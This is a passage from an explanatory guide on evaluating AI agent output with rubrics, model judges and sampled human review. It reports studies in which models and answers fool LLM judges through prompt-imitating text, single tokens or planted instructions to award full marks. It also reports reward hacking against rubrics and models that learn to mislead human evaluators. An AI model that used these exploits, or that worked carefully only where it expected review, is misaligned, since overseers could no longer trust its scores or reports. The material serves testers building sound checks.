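Wording these items as faults, as in the table, helps because the judge can then quote the fault. But an empty explanation has no false statements and no padding, so it would vacuously pass a rubric made only of such items.

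Here is a poor item:

- The explanation is accurate, clear and well supported.

It makes three requirements, gives the judge no facts and can be met by a confident tone. A better version would be:

- Mandatory: says that the clerk swapped two digits of the amount, in any wording. Quote the words.
- Mandatory: makes no statement that the invoice, the bank statement or the saved ledger contradicts. If it does, quote both the statement and the record.
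- Minus 1 point: contains a sentence that would fit any correction. Quote the sentence.

The rewrite drops "clear", since whether an accountant finds the explanation clear is a better question for an accountant.

The first of these items is safe only because the designer planted the error and knows its cause. In a real ledger, the records might show only that $540 should have been $450. An item that required the agent to state a cause would then reward it for making one up.

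### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a language model writes the rubric. They built 169 tasks, each with a few documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support. For example, the evidence may be too thin, the sources may conflict, or the question may rest on a false premise, and an honest answer has to say so. Each task also has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must do and which claims it must not make.

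The test uses a chain of models:

1. A generator reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points. It doesn't see the certificate, and nothing tells it that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and a prepared honest one without knowing which is which.
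4. An oracle, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attacker has exploited the rubric if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task required a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contained no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for the answer "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant zero probability, and another 15 for avoiding uncertain language. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36.

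Qin and colleagues compared eleven rubric generators on 150 of the tasks. The share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rates were higher on 45 hard tasks, from 36% to 98%, partly because Qin and colleagues chose tasks on which the attacker had already beaten at least two of three generators.

They also turned the certificates for the 45 hard tasks into rubrics. These faithful rubrics rewarded the honest behavior and gave zero to any answer with an unsupported claim, which in effect made supporting every claim a mandatory item. The attacker exploited none of the 45. This is encouraging, but the oracle used the same certificates, so any mistake in them would affect both the rubrics and the final test.

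One comparison used the same generic rubric for every hard task. It rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the tasks, and the task-specific rubrics from seven of the eleven generators did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific item exactly which false claim to make. The other four generators, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, did better than the generic rubric, so specific items don't necessarily make a rubric easier to exploit. But whoever puts a fact into an item should check it against the evidence first, because the judge will probably assume it is true.

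Telling the generator to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped only somewhat. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. The first two drops could be due to chance.

Rubrics from the same generator can also vary in quality. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some but not all of them on 27 of the 45 tasks. Testing therefore needs to cover the specific rubric that will be used.

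All these rates depend heavily on the oracle. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, with attacks by GPT-5.5 and the judge's scores, and changed nothing except the oracle:

| Oracle | Rubrics counted as exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

The other two oracles flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, plus many more. It isn't clear which oracle is right. One researcher had earlier marked 40 answers without seeing the oracle's verdicts and agreed with Opus 5 on 38, but those were different answers. An audit also found that some of the prepared honest answers didn't fully meet their certificates. The 8% to 26% range is therefore specific to one oracle, and another might have produced much higher rates or even a different ranking.

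The results also come from answers written to beat the rubric. In a small test without an attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the generated rubric never ranked a dishonest answer first. A flawed rubric may therefore do little harm until something optimizes against it, as happens when developers train a model on rubric scores.

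Transaction 217 is the dangerous case in the ledger because its invoice is missing. The criterion "States the correct amount for transaction 217" would reward a guess, so the rubric should instead use the criteria for a justified refusal.

### Repairing a rubric by attacking it

Yang and colleagues use attacks to improve a rubric before anyone relies on it. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote directly from the task, then repeats these steps:

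1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every item but fail the task badly, and states what is wrong with it.
2. A judge marks the answer. If it misses any item, the attack has failed.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault.
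5. The first judge marks the same answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now misses an item and a reviewing model agrees that the change is justified and doesn't exclude valid answers.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.09% of pairs on average, counting ties as half. Rubrics written directly by the same model did so in 70.11% of pairs, and those from the best competing method in 73.97%. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of items rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

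Writing out the bad answer mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.69%. When it wrote answers to fit the rubric but didn't try to make them bad, accuracy was 72.80%. This suggests that someone writing a rubric by hand should also write a few bad answers that meet every item, instead of just rereading the items for gaps.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on the rubric scores. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods, though the final assessment also came from a model judge.

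None of this measures how often an attacker can still exploit the finished rubric. RubricArmor also weights all items equally and accepts a repair if the bad answer misses one of them, so with five items that answer could still score 80%. If the fault is serious, the repaired item should be mandatory.

### Testing the judge

A sound rubric is of little use if the judge applies it badly. The UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* calls for evidence that a judge is accurate, is self-consistent and agrees with people. It also calls for a design that resists adversarial inputs.

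To test agreement, an accountant marks every item on a sample of explanations without seeing the judge's marks. The comparison should be item by item, because both might give an explanation 7 points for different reasons. Simple percentages can also mislead. If 95 of 100 explanations meet an item, a judge that always answers "yes" agrees with the accountant 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

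κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater answers "yes". For the judge that always answers "yes", both are 0.95, so κ is 0.

High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge handles strange ones. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model" that gave the same response to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge chose between two answers, the null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two similar benchmarks.

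The successful constant text imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, with a fake instruction to output nothing and two fake empty answers. The judge apparently treated these as the real question and answers. Plain appeals for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons.

A year later, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even less effort could fool some judges. The researchers noticed the problem when a model they were training began to answer questions with little more than "Solution" and still got credit. They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". Although the judges had the correct answer to compare with, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B had agreed closely with people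 (κ = 0.88).

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. That fits a result from Zhao and colleagues, who tried removing the question and showing the judge only the response and the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false accepts then fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Another remedy they tried, asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts, helped on some sets and made things worse on others.

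Later judges seem less vulnerable to single tokens, though the evidence is patchy. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, tried the attack on five judges in a security setting. It changed at most 20% of verdicts, and none for three of the judges. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, reports that an attack that searches for tokens suited to a particular judge pushed the false-accept rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic tokens produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. The strongest current models may well do better, and a tester can check by submitting a blank explanation and a colon.

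Text addressed to the judge has also become less effective at raising scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) inserted an order to award the maximum score into exam essays. With a simple, unprotected grading prompt, the essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested similar text in research papers that had first received low scores. GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96% of the papers from one conference, while GPT-5.4 did so in 9.5% of cases. RubricArmor's judge prompt tells the model to treat instructions inside an answer as content to evaluate, which is a sensible precaution.

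Ordinary, plausible explanations may now be a bigger problem for model judges than empty phrases. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges to assess answers to questions about images without a reference answer, then asked again with an explanation added to each answer. The judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when the explanation was generic and had no real content, so a judge that rejects empty phrases may still accept a specific falsehood.

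The judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but they also accepted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed this leniency, so both error rates are necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient in the main test, though Luna did on another set of images.

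For the ledger, a basic set of bad explanations would be:

- a blank explanation, and one consisting of a full stop
- the same sentence for all 12 corrections, such as "Corrected after checking the records"
- a good explanation attached to the wrong transaction
- a specific, well-written explanation with an invented reason
- a wrong explanation that ends by telling the grader to mark every item as met

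The judge should fail all of these and pass good explanations written in several different styles.

If a model judge accepts too many wrong answers, giving it the right answer may help more than rewording the prompt. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus marked 4,530 answers using the computed results. It accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. Two small Qwen3 models that had source passages but not the results agreed with the correct marking only about 70% of the time.

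The judge must also be able to see the work. Shi and colleagues gave a judge a perfect financial memo, but their software had extracted the text without the charts. The memo scored 0.5, yet the judge marked the chart items as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them. When the researchers added a model that could read the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

Finally, the tester should submit the same explanation several times. If a judge accepts a bad explanation 10% of the time and the agent may resubmit it, five independent attempts give a 41% chance that at least one is accepted. Reusing the first verdict for identical text prevents this. A vote among different judges helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

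### Adding a judge to a code check

A short proof by Bhardwaj and colleagues is the basis for the rule that work should pass only if both the code check and the judge accept it.

Let D be the set of defective outputs and C the set of correct ones. Let K be the set of outputs the code check passes and J the set the judge passes.

1. If both must pass, the process accepts only the outputs in K ∩ J.
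2. Every defective output in K ∩ J is also in K. The process therefore accepts no defective output that the code check alone would have refused, and the false-accept rate α cannot rise.
3. Every correct output outside K is also outside K ∩ J. The process therefore refuses every correct output that the code check refuses, and perhaps others, so the false-reject rate β cannot fall.
4. If either may pass, the process accepts K ∪ J, which contains all of K. It may accept more defective outputs and refuse fewer correct ones, so α cannot fall and β cannot rise.

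Suppose the tester from the first example, who had 50 faulty and 50 correct ledgers, adds a judge and gets these results:

| Process | Faulty outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code check alone | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Judge alone | 19 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Both must pass | 4 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Either may pass | 25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

This judge makes more false accepts and more false rejects than the code check, but requiring both to pass still removes six of the ten false accepts, though it adds five false rejects. If passing either one is enough, anyone who can fool the judge can bypass the code check. The software by Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore only supports requiring both, and raises an error if someone configures another arrangement.

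Even so, the code check will always pass an explanation with the right amounts but an invented reason, so the result depends on the judge alone.

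## Designing sampled human review

A rubric covers only the faults its author thought to list. Suppose the agent correctly explains that a clerk swapped two digits in transaction 118, but names the clerk in a file that the whole company can read. The work could pass every rubric item, yet an accountant reading the file would probably object. The main reason to have people review some of the work is that they can reject it for a fault that no written criterion mentions.

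### What reviewers find that tests miss

The clearest evidence comes from software. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches (code changes) written by five AI models. Maintainers decide which patches a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that normally scores patches with automated tests, and most of the patches had passed those tests.

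The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

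Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also affects estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success is judged by the tests, but that the figure drops to about 8 minutes if it is judged by the maintainers' decisions.

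In an earlier, smaller comparison by METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had missing or incorrect documentation.

These gaps probably don't carry over to current agents, because the newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every model had a single attempt with no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. Once a reviewer has named them, some could become written criteria, such as a requirement to document new functions. Others are harder to turn into criteria. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), many of maintainers' reasons for calling a contribution AI slop depend on subjective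 judgements, such as whether the change is pointless.

A reviewer can also accept good work that a test rejects. OpenAI points out that tests written for one patch may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only 1 of 27 issues, but people had already screened that benchmark for overly strict tests.

### How many outputs to review

Few organisations can have people review everything an agent produces. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which agents increased the amount of code written but not software shipped,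 which would fit a shortage of reviewers.

Reviewing a random sample is the usual compromise. As with the generated ledgers, the chance of seeing no defect in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the defect rate. If 2% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who checks 50 of them has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of seeing no defect.

The same formula shows how much a clean sample proves. The 95% upper bound is the defect rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

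(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no defects, the defect rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Fifty clean outputs therefore show only that the defect rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 clean outputs, the smallest sample for which a 1% defect rate would produce no defects less than 5% of the time.

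This bound holds only if the outputs are independent. An accountant who reviews 25 whole ledgers with 12 explanations each checks 300 explanations, but an agent that misreads the invoice format in one ledger will probably get all 12 of its explanations wrong. The safe sample size is therefore 25, which puts the bound at about 11% if every ledger is clean. Sampling one or two explanations from each of many ledgers is usually better, although the reviewer has to open more files.

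### Choosing which outputs to review

A simple random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 corrections, of which 900 are routine and 100 involve missing or conflicting documents. A random sample of 50 would include about five of the difficult ones. Stratified sampling divides the work into groups, or strata, and takes a separate random sample from each.

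If the accountant reviews 50 corrections from each group and finds 1 defect among the routine ones and 10 among the difficult ones, the rates are 2% and 20%. The overall rate has to reflect the size of each group:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Dividing 11 defects by 100 reviews gives 11%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the overall defect rate because difficult corrections make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work.

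If the plan is to accept the agent after 299 clean outputs, the accountant can safely stop and reject it at the first defect. If the true defect rate is 5%, this takes 20 reviews on average. Sequential sampling uses rules like this to decide after each result whether to continue.

Changing the acceptance rule after seeing a defect makes a bad agent more likely to pass. A plan that allows one defect needs 473 outputs to show a defect rate below 1%. An accountant who finds one defect in the first 299 might continue to 473 and accept the agent if there are no more. This combined rule gives an agent with a 1% defect rate about a 7.6% chance of acceptance, instead of the 5% it would have under either plan alone. Starting again with a new sample after every defect is worse, since five attempts give that agent about a 22% chance. The accountant should fix the stopping rule in advance and count every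 attempt.

All these calculations also assume that the agent can't predict what the accountant will review. If the accountant always checks the first ten corrections, or only those above $1,000, an agent could do careful work on those and careless work on the rest. The review would then find few defects even if there were many. The selection should happen after the agent submits its work, using random numbers that the agent can't read, and every correction, including those in the routine group, needs some chance of being selected.

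If the accountant reviews a random 10% of corrections, a single bad one escapes 90% of the time, and twelve bad ones all escape about 28% of the time. Sampling is therefore good for estimating how reliable an agent is, but a poor defence against a rare and very costly mistake. The accountant should review every correction that could do serious harm.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A small human sample can also correct the results of a model judge that marks everything. Suppose the agent has written 3,300 explanations across 275 ledgers and the judge accepts 70% of them. The judge is known to accept 95% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones, so β is 0.05 and α is 0.20. If θ is the share of explanations that are good, the judge's pass rate p is:

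p = θ(1 − β) + (1 − θ)α

Rearranging this gives:

θ = (p − α) / (1 − α − β) = (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

About 67% of the explanations are therefore good. In a group of 300, 200 would be good and 100 bad. The judge would accept 190 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, or 70% of the group. Nearly a tenth of the accepted explanations would be bad, and the calculation doesn't show which ones.

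Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that an uncorrected pass rate can be wrong in either direction. With the ledger judge's error rates, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than 80% of the explanations are good and too low when more than 80% are. For example, the judge would accept only 95% of the explanations if all of them were good.

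Prediction-powered inference is a more general method, which also works for numerical scores. For the ledger, it has three steps:

1. The judge marks every explanation.
2. An accountant marks a random sample from the same batch without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The tester works out the average difference between the accountant's marks and the judge's on that sample, and adds it to the judge's result for the rest of the batch.

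If the accountant accepts 200 explanations in a sample of 300 and the judge accepts 210 of the same 300, the accountant's acceptance rate is 3.3 percentage points lower. Subtracting that difference corrects the judge's 70% to 66.7%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that such an estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased, because the human sample measures the bias. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the accountant's poorly.

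Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the ledger, if the accountant and the judge both mark 300 explanations and the judge alone marks the other 3,000:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
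| Accountant's sample alone | ±5.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 |

The accountant would have to mark about 650 explanations to reach ±3.6 without the judge. The judge saves a lot of work here, but a weaker one might save almost none. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than the human sample alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough. In a similar setting, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of comparisons.

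Prediction-powered inference is the more precise method, but it needs a human sample that represents the current batch. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the accountant's marks come from an older batch with fewer bad explanations. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays valid as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed.

Those error rates may well change when the agent does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. PPI++ with separate human marks for each model correctly put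 Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, so no correction fully made up for the poor judge.

A new version of the ledger agent therefore needs new human marks. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report whether and how they corrected the judge's results, how many human marks they used, the judge's error rates for each model, and confidence intervals. If the judge is poor, evaluators should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the best result.

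According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies this method to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which outputs people mark next. An accountant who checks more corrections of one kind after finding a defect in one of them would break that assumption, although newer versions of the method allow this. Disputed cases sent to the accountant can't serve as the random sample, because they are probably harder than the rest.

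### How a review becomes vacuous

A reviewer who approves everything will find no defects in 299 outputs, and the formula will still give a bound of 1%, so the result is as vacuous as a pass from a check that examined nothing.

A change can be merged without careful review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined 2,019 code changes made with an AI agent and submitted to projects on GitHub. In 95% of the merged cases, the person who submitted the change also merged it, and 90% of the changes had no approval from any other account. The median time from submission to merging was under half an hour. Some of these people may have read the code carefully before submitting it, but a merge is poor evidence of an independent review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge indicates little about the quality of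 the code afterwards.

Reviewers may trust AI-written code less than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganised code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. These are stated intentions, and a tired reviewer with 40 changes waiting may behave differently.

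A reviewer may also see too little. If the accountant reads only a summary in which the agent claims to have matched all 12 corrections to invoices, the review is still a self-attested check, even though a person does it. A longer explanation from the agent won't help unless the accountant compares it with the records.

The hardest case is a careful reviewer who is persuaded by a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are expected to approve. On reading questions and programming problems, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong, though nobody had instructed them to mislead. The reward measured correctness imperfectly, and exploiting the evaluators' weaknesses was one way to increase the reward.

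To test this account, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on true correctness. Correct answers became more common, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure". On the programming problems, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Rising approval may therefore be a bad sign if nobody measures correctness separately.

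Cai and colleagues tested model judges in 2026 and found that they also accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible explanation. This is a good reason for a reviewer to form an opinion before reading the agent's, although it doesn't prove that people reviewing current agents make the same mistake as often.

### A review protocol for the ledger

The order in which the accountant opens the files matters, because the agent's explanation suggests an answer. A review could go like this:

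1. After the agent submits its work, a program that it can't access randomly selects some of its corrections. It also selects some entries that the agent left alone, since a list of corrections can't reveal an error the agent missed.
2. The accountant opens the original entry, the invoice and the bank statement, then writes down what the entry should be and, if the records show it, what went wrong.
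3. The accountant opens the corrected ledger and compares the entry with that answer.
4. Only then does the accountant read the agent's explanation, checking each factual statement against the records.
5. If the explanation describes something the agent did, such as searching for a missing invoice, the accountant confirms it in the trace.
6. The accountant records a verdict, the documents that support it, and any fault that the criteria don't mention. "Could not decide" is a permitted verdict and does not count as a pass.
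7. The accountant then sees the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a second accountant reviews the case without seeing either verdict.

For transaction 118, the accountant would have written "$450, digits swapped" before reading the invented explanation that the supplier granted a $90 discount. The conflict between the two should make the invention stand out.

To measure the accountant's miss rate, the tester mixes in explanations with planted defects, such as an invented reason or a reference to the wrong invoice. These should look like the agent's real work, and the tester must remove them before anyone uses the ledger. The tester should also include some explanations known to be good, because reviewers reject good work too. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had accepted.

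Suppose the accountant catches 16 of 20 planted defects, a miss rate of 20%. If they then find no defects in 299 real explanations, the upper bound on the defect rate rises from 1% to 1%/0.8, or 1.25%. Getting it back below 1% would take 373 clean explanations. The miss rate is also a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 planted defects. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, and at 44% the bound would be about 1.8%. If the accountant catches none of the planted defects, the clean result is no evidence of the agent's quality.

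Planted defects test the accountant only on the kinds of fault the tester thought of, but the accountant is there partly to notice other kinds. A second accountant can independently review the same real explanations to help estimate how many defects were missed. If one finds 10 defects, the other finds 8, and 6 are the same, they have found 12 between them. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, so they have probably missed one. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, and the true total would be higher if the same persuasive explanations fooled both accountants.

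## How optimised agents exploit gaps in the criteria

A check with low error rates can still let through a lot of bad work once an agent is optimised against it. Suppose 30% of an agent's ledgers are good, and the false-accept rate (α) and false-reject rate (β) are both 5%. Out of 1,000 ledgers, the check accepts 285 of the 300 good ones and 35 of the 700 bad ones, so about 11% of the accepted ledgers are defective. If g is the share of good outputs, the defective share of accepted work is:

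(1 − g)α / [(1 − g)α + g(1 − β)]

If α rises to 40%, the check accepts 280 bad ledgers along with the same 285 good ones, so about half of the accepted work is defective.

α can rise even if nobody touches the check. Suppose 95% of the bad ledgers contain a wrong amount, which the check always catches, and the other 5% contain only an invented reason, which it never catches. That gives an α of 5%. If the agent changes so that 40% of its bad ledgers have only an invented reason, α is 40%, although the code is the same.

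### Selection, retries and training

The simplest way to optimise against a check is to produce several outputs and keep one that passes. If the agent can't do the task, every output is bad, but a check that passes 5% of bad outputs (α = 5%) still has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts.

Allowing retries also makes the accepted work worse overall. Suppose an agent always does 30 of 100 tasks correctly and always fails the other 70. With one attempt at each task, the check accepts about 28.5 good outputs and 3.5 bad ones, so 11% of the accepted work is defective. With the same agent and check but up to ten attempts at each task, the check accepts all 30 good outputs and about 28 bad ones, so 48% of the accepted work is defective.

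Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that makes the same mistake ten times will fail a deterministic check ten times, so the 40% figure may be too high. But if the process keeps the highest-scoring output instead of the first that passes, it will tend to pick the outputs that the judge overrates most.

An agent that retries with feedback learns why it failed. This often helps it do the work properly, as it did in SpecHarness, but it also shows the agent what the check looks for. If the check reports that explanation 7 doesn't mention the bank statement, the agent can add a sentence about it without opening the statement. The formula for independent attempts no longer applies, and the chance of a false accept could be well above 40%.

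Training changes the model itself, so its effects carry over to every later task. In the simplest form of training, developers collect outputs that passed the check and train the model to imitate them. Suppose the model imitates them perfectly, and the check always gives the same verdict on the same kind of output. In the first example, 89% of the accepted ledgers were good, so the share of good ledgers the agent produces rises from 30% to 89%. But the other 11% all have faults that the check misses, so α rises from 5% to 100%. Real training is messier, but an agent can get much better while its check becomes useless for finding the remaining faults.

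### Training against a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) examines what happens when the score comes from a rubric. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

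A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Its marks never affected training. Each member agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other, though the panel isn't a perfect standard.

The researchers compared the judge with the panel every 25 training steps. For each rubric item, let N be 1 if the training judge credits the item now but didn't credit it at the previous comparison. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w as the item's weight, the exploitation rate is:

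E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

This is the share of newly credited items that every panel member considers unmet. An item doesn't count if even one member accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
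| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave nearly the same result in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the model's score is false. Some of the rise may also come from the judge's random errors rather than exploitation, because those errors make up more of the new credits once the model runs out of real improvements. But the model trained with the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained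 with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that didn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score gave no such warning.

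### Three errors that judges repeat

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited items. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in a sentence, and the descriptions fell into three groups:

- Accepting part of a requirement (36.0%). The item asks for the cause of the error and the invoice number, and the judge accepts an explanation that gives only the number.
- Treating implied content as stated (34.6%). The explanation says that $540 became $450, and the judge credits it with saying that the clerk swapped two digits.
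- Accepting a loose match (29.4%). The item asks how the correction changes total costs, and the judge accepts any sentence about costs.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. So training seems to have multiplied errors the judge was already making, which a tester could have found beforehand.

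Under the grading instructions, the judges already had to mark an item as unmet if any part was missing. Missing one of two required parts was still the largest single cause, at 32.9%. This is another reason to keep rubric items atomic, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether doing so helps.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

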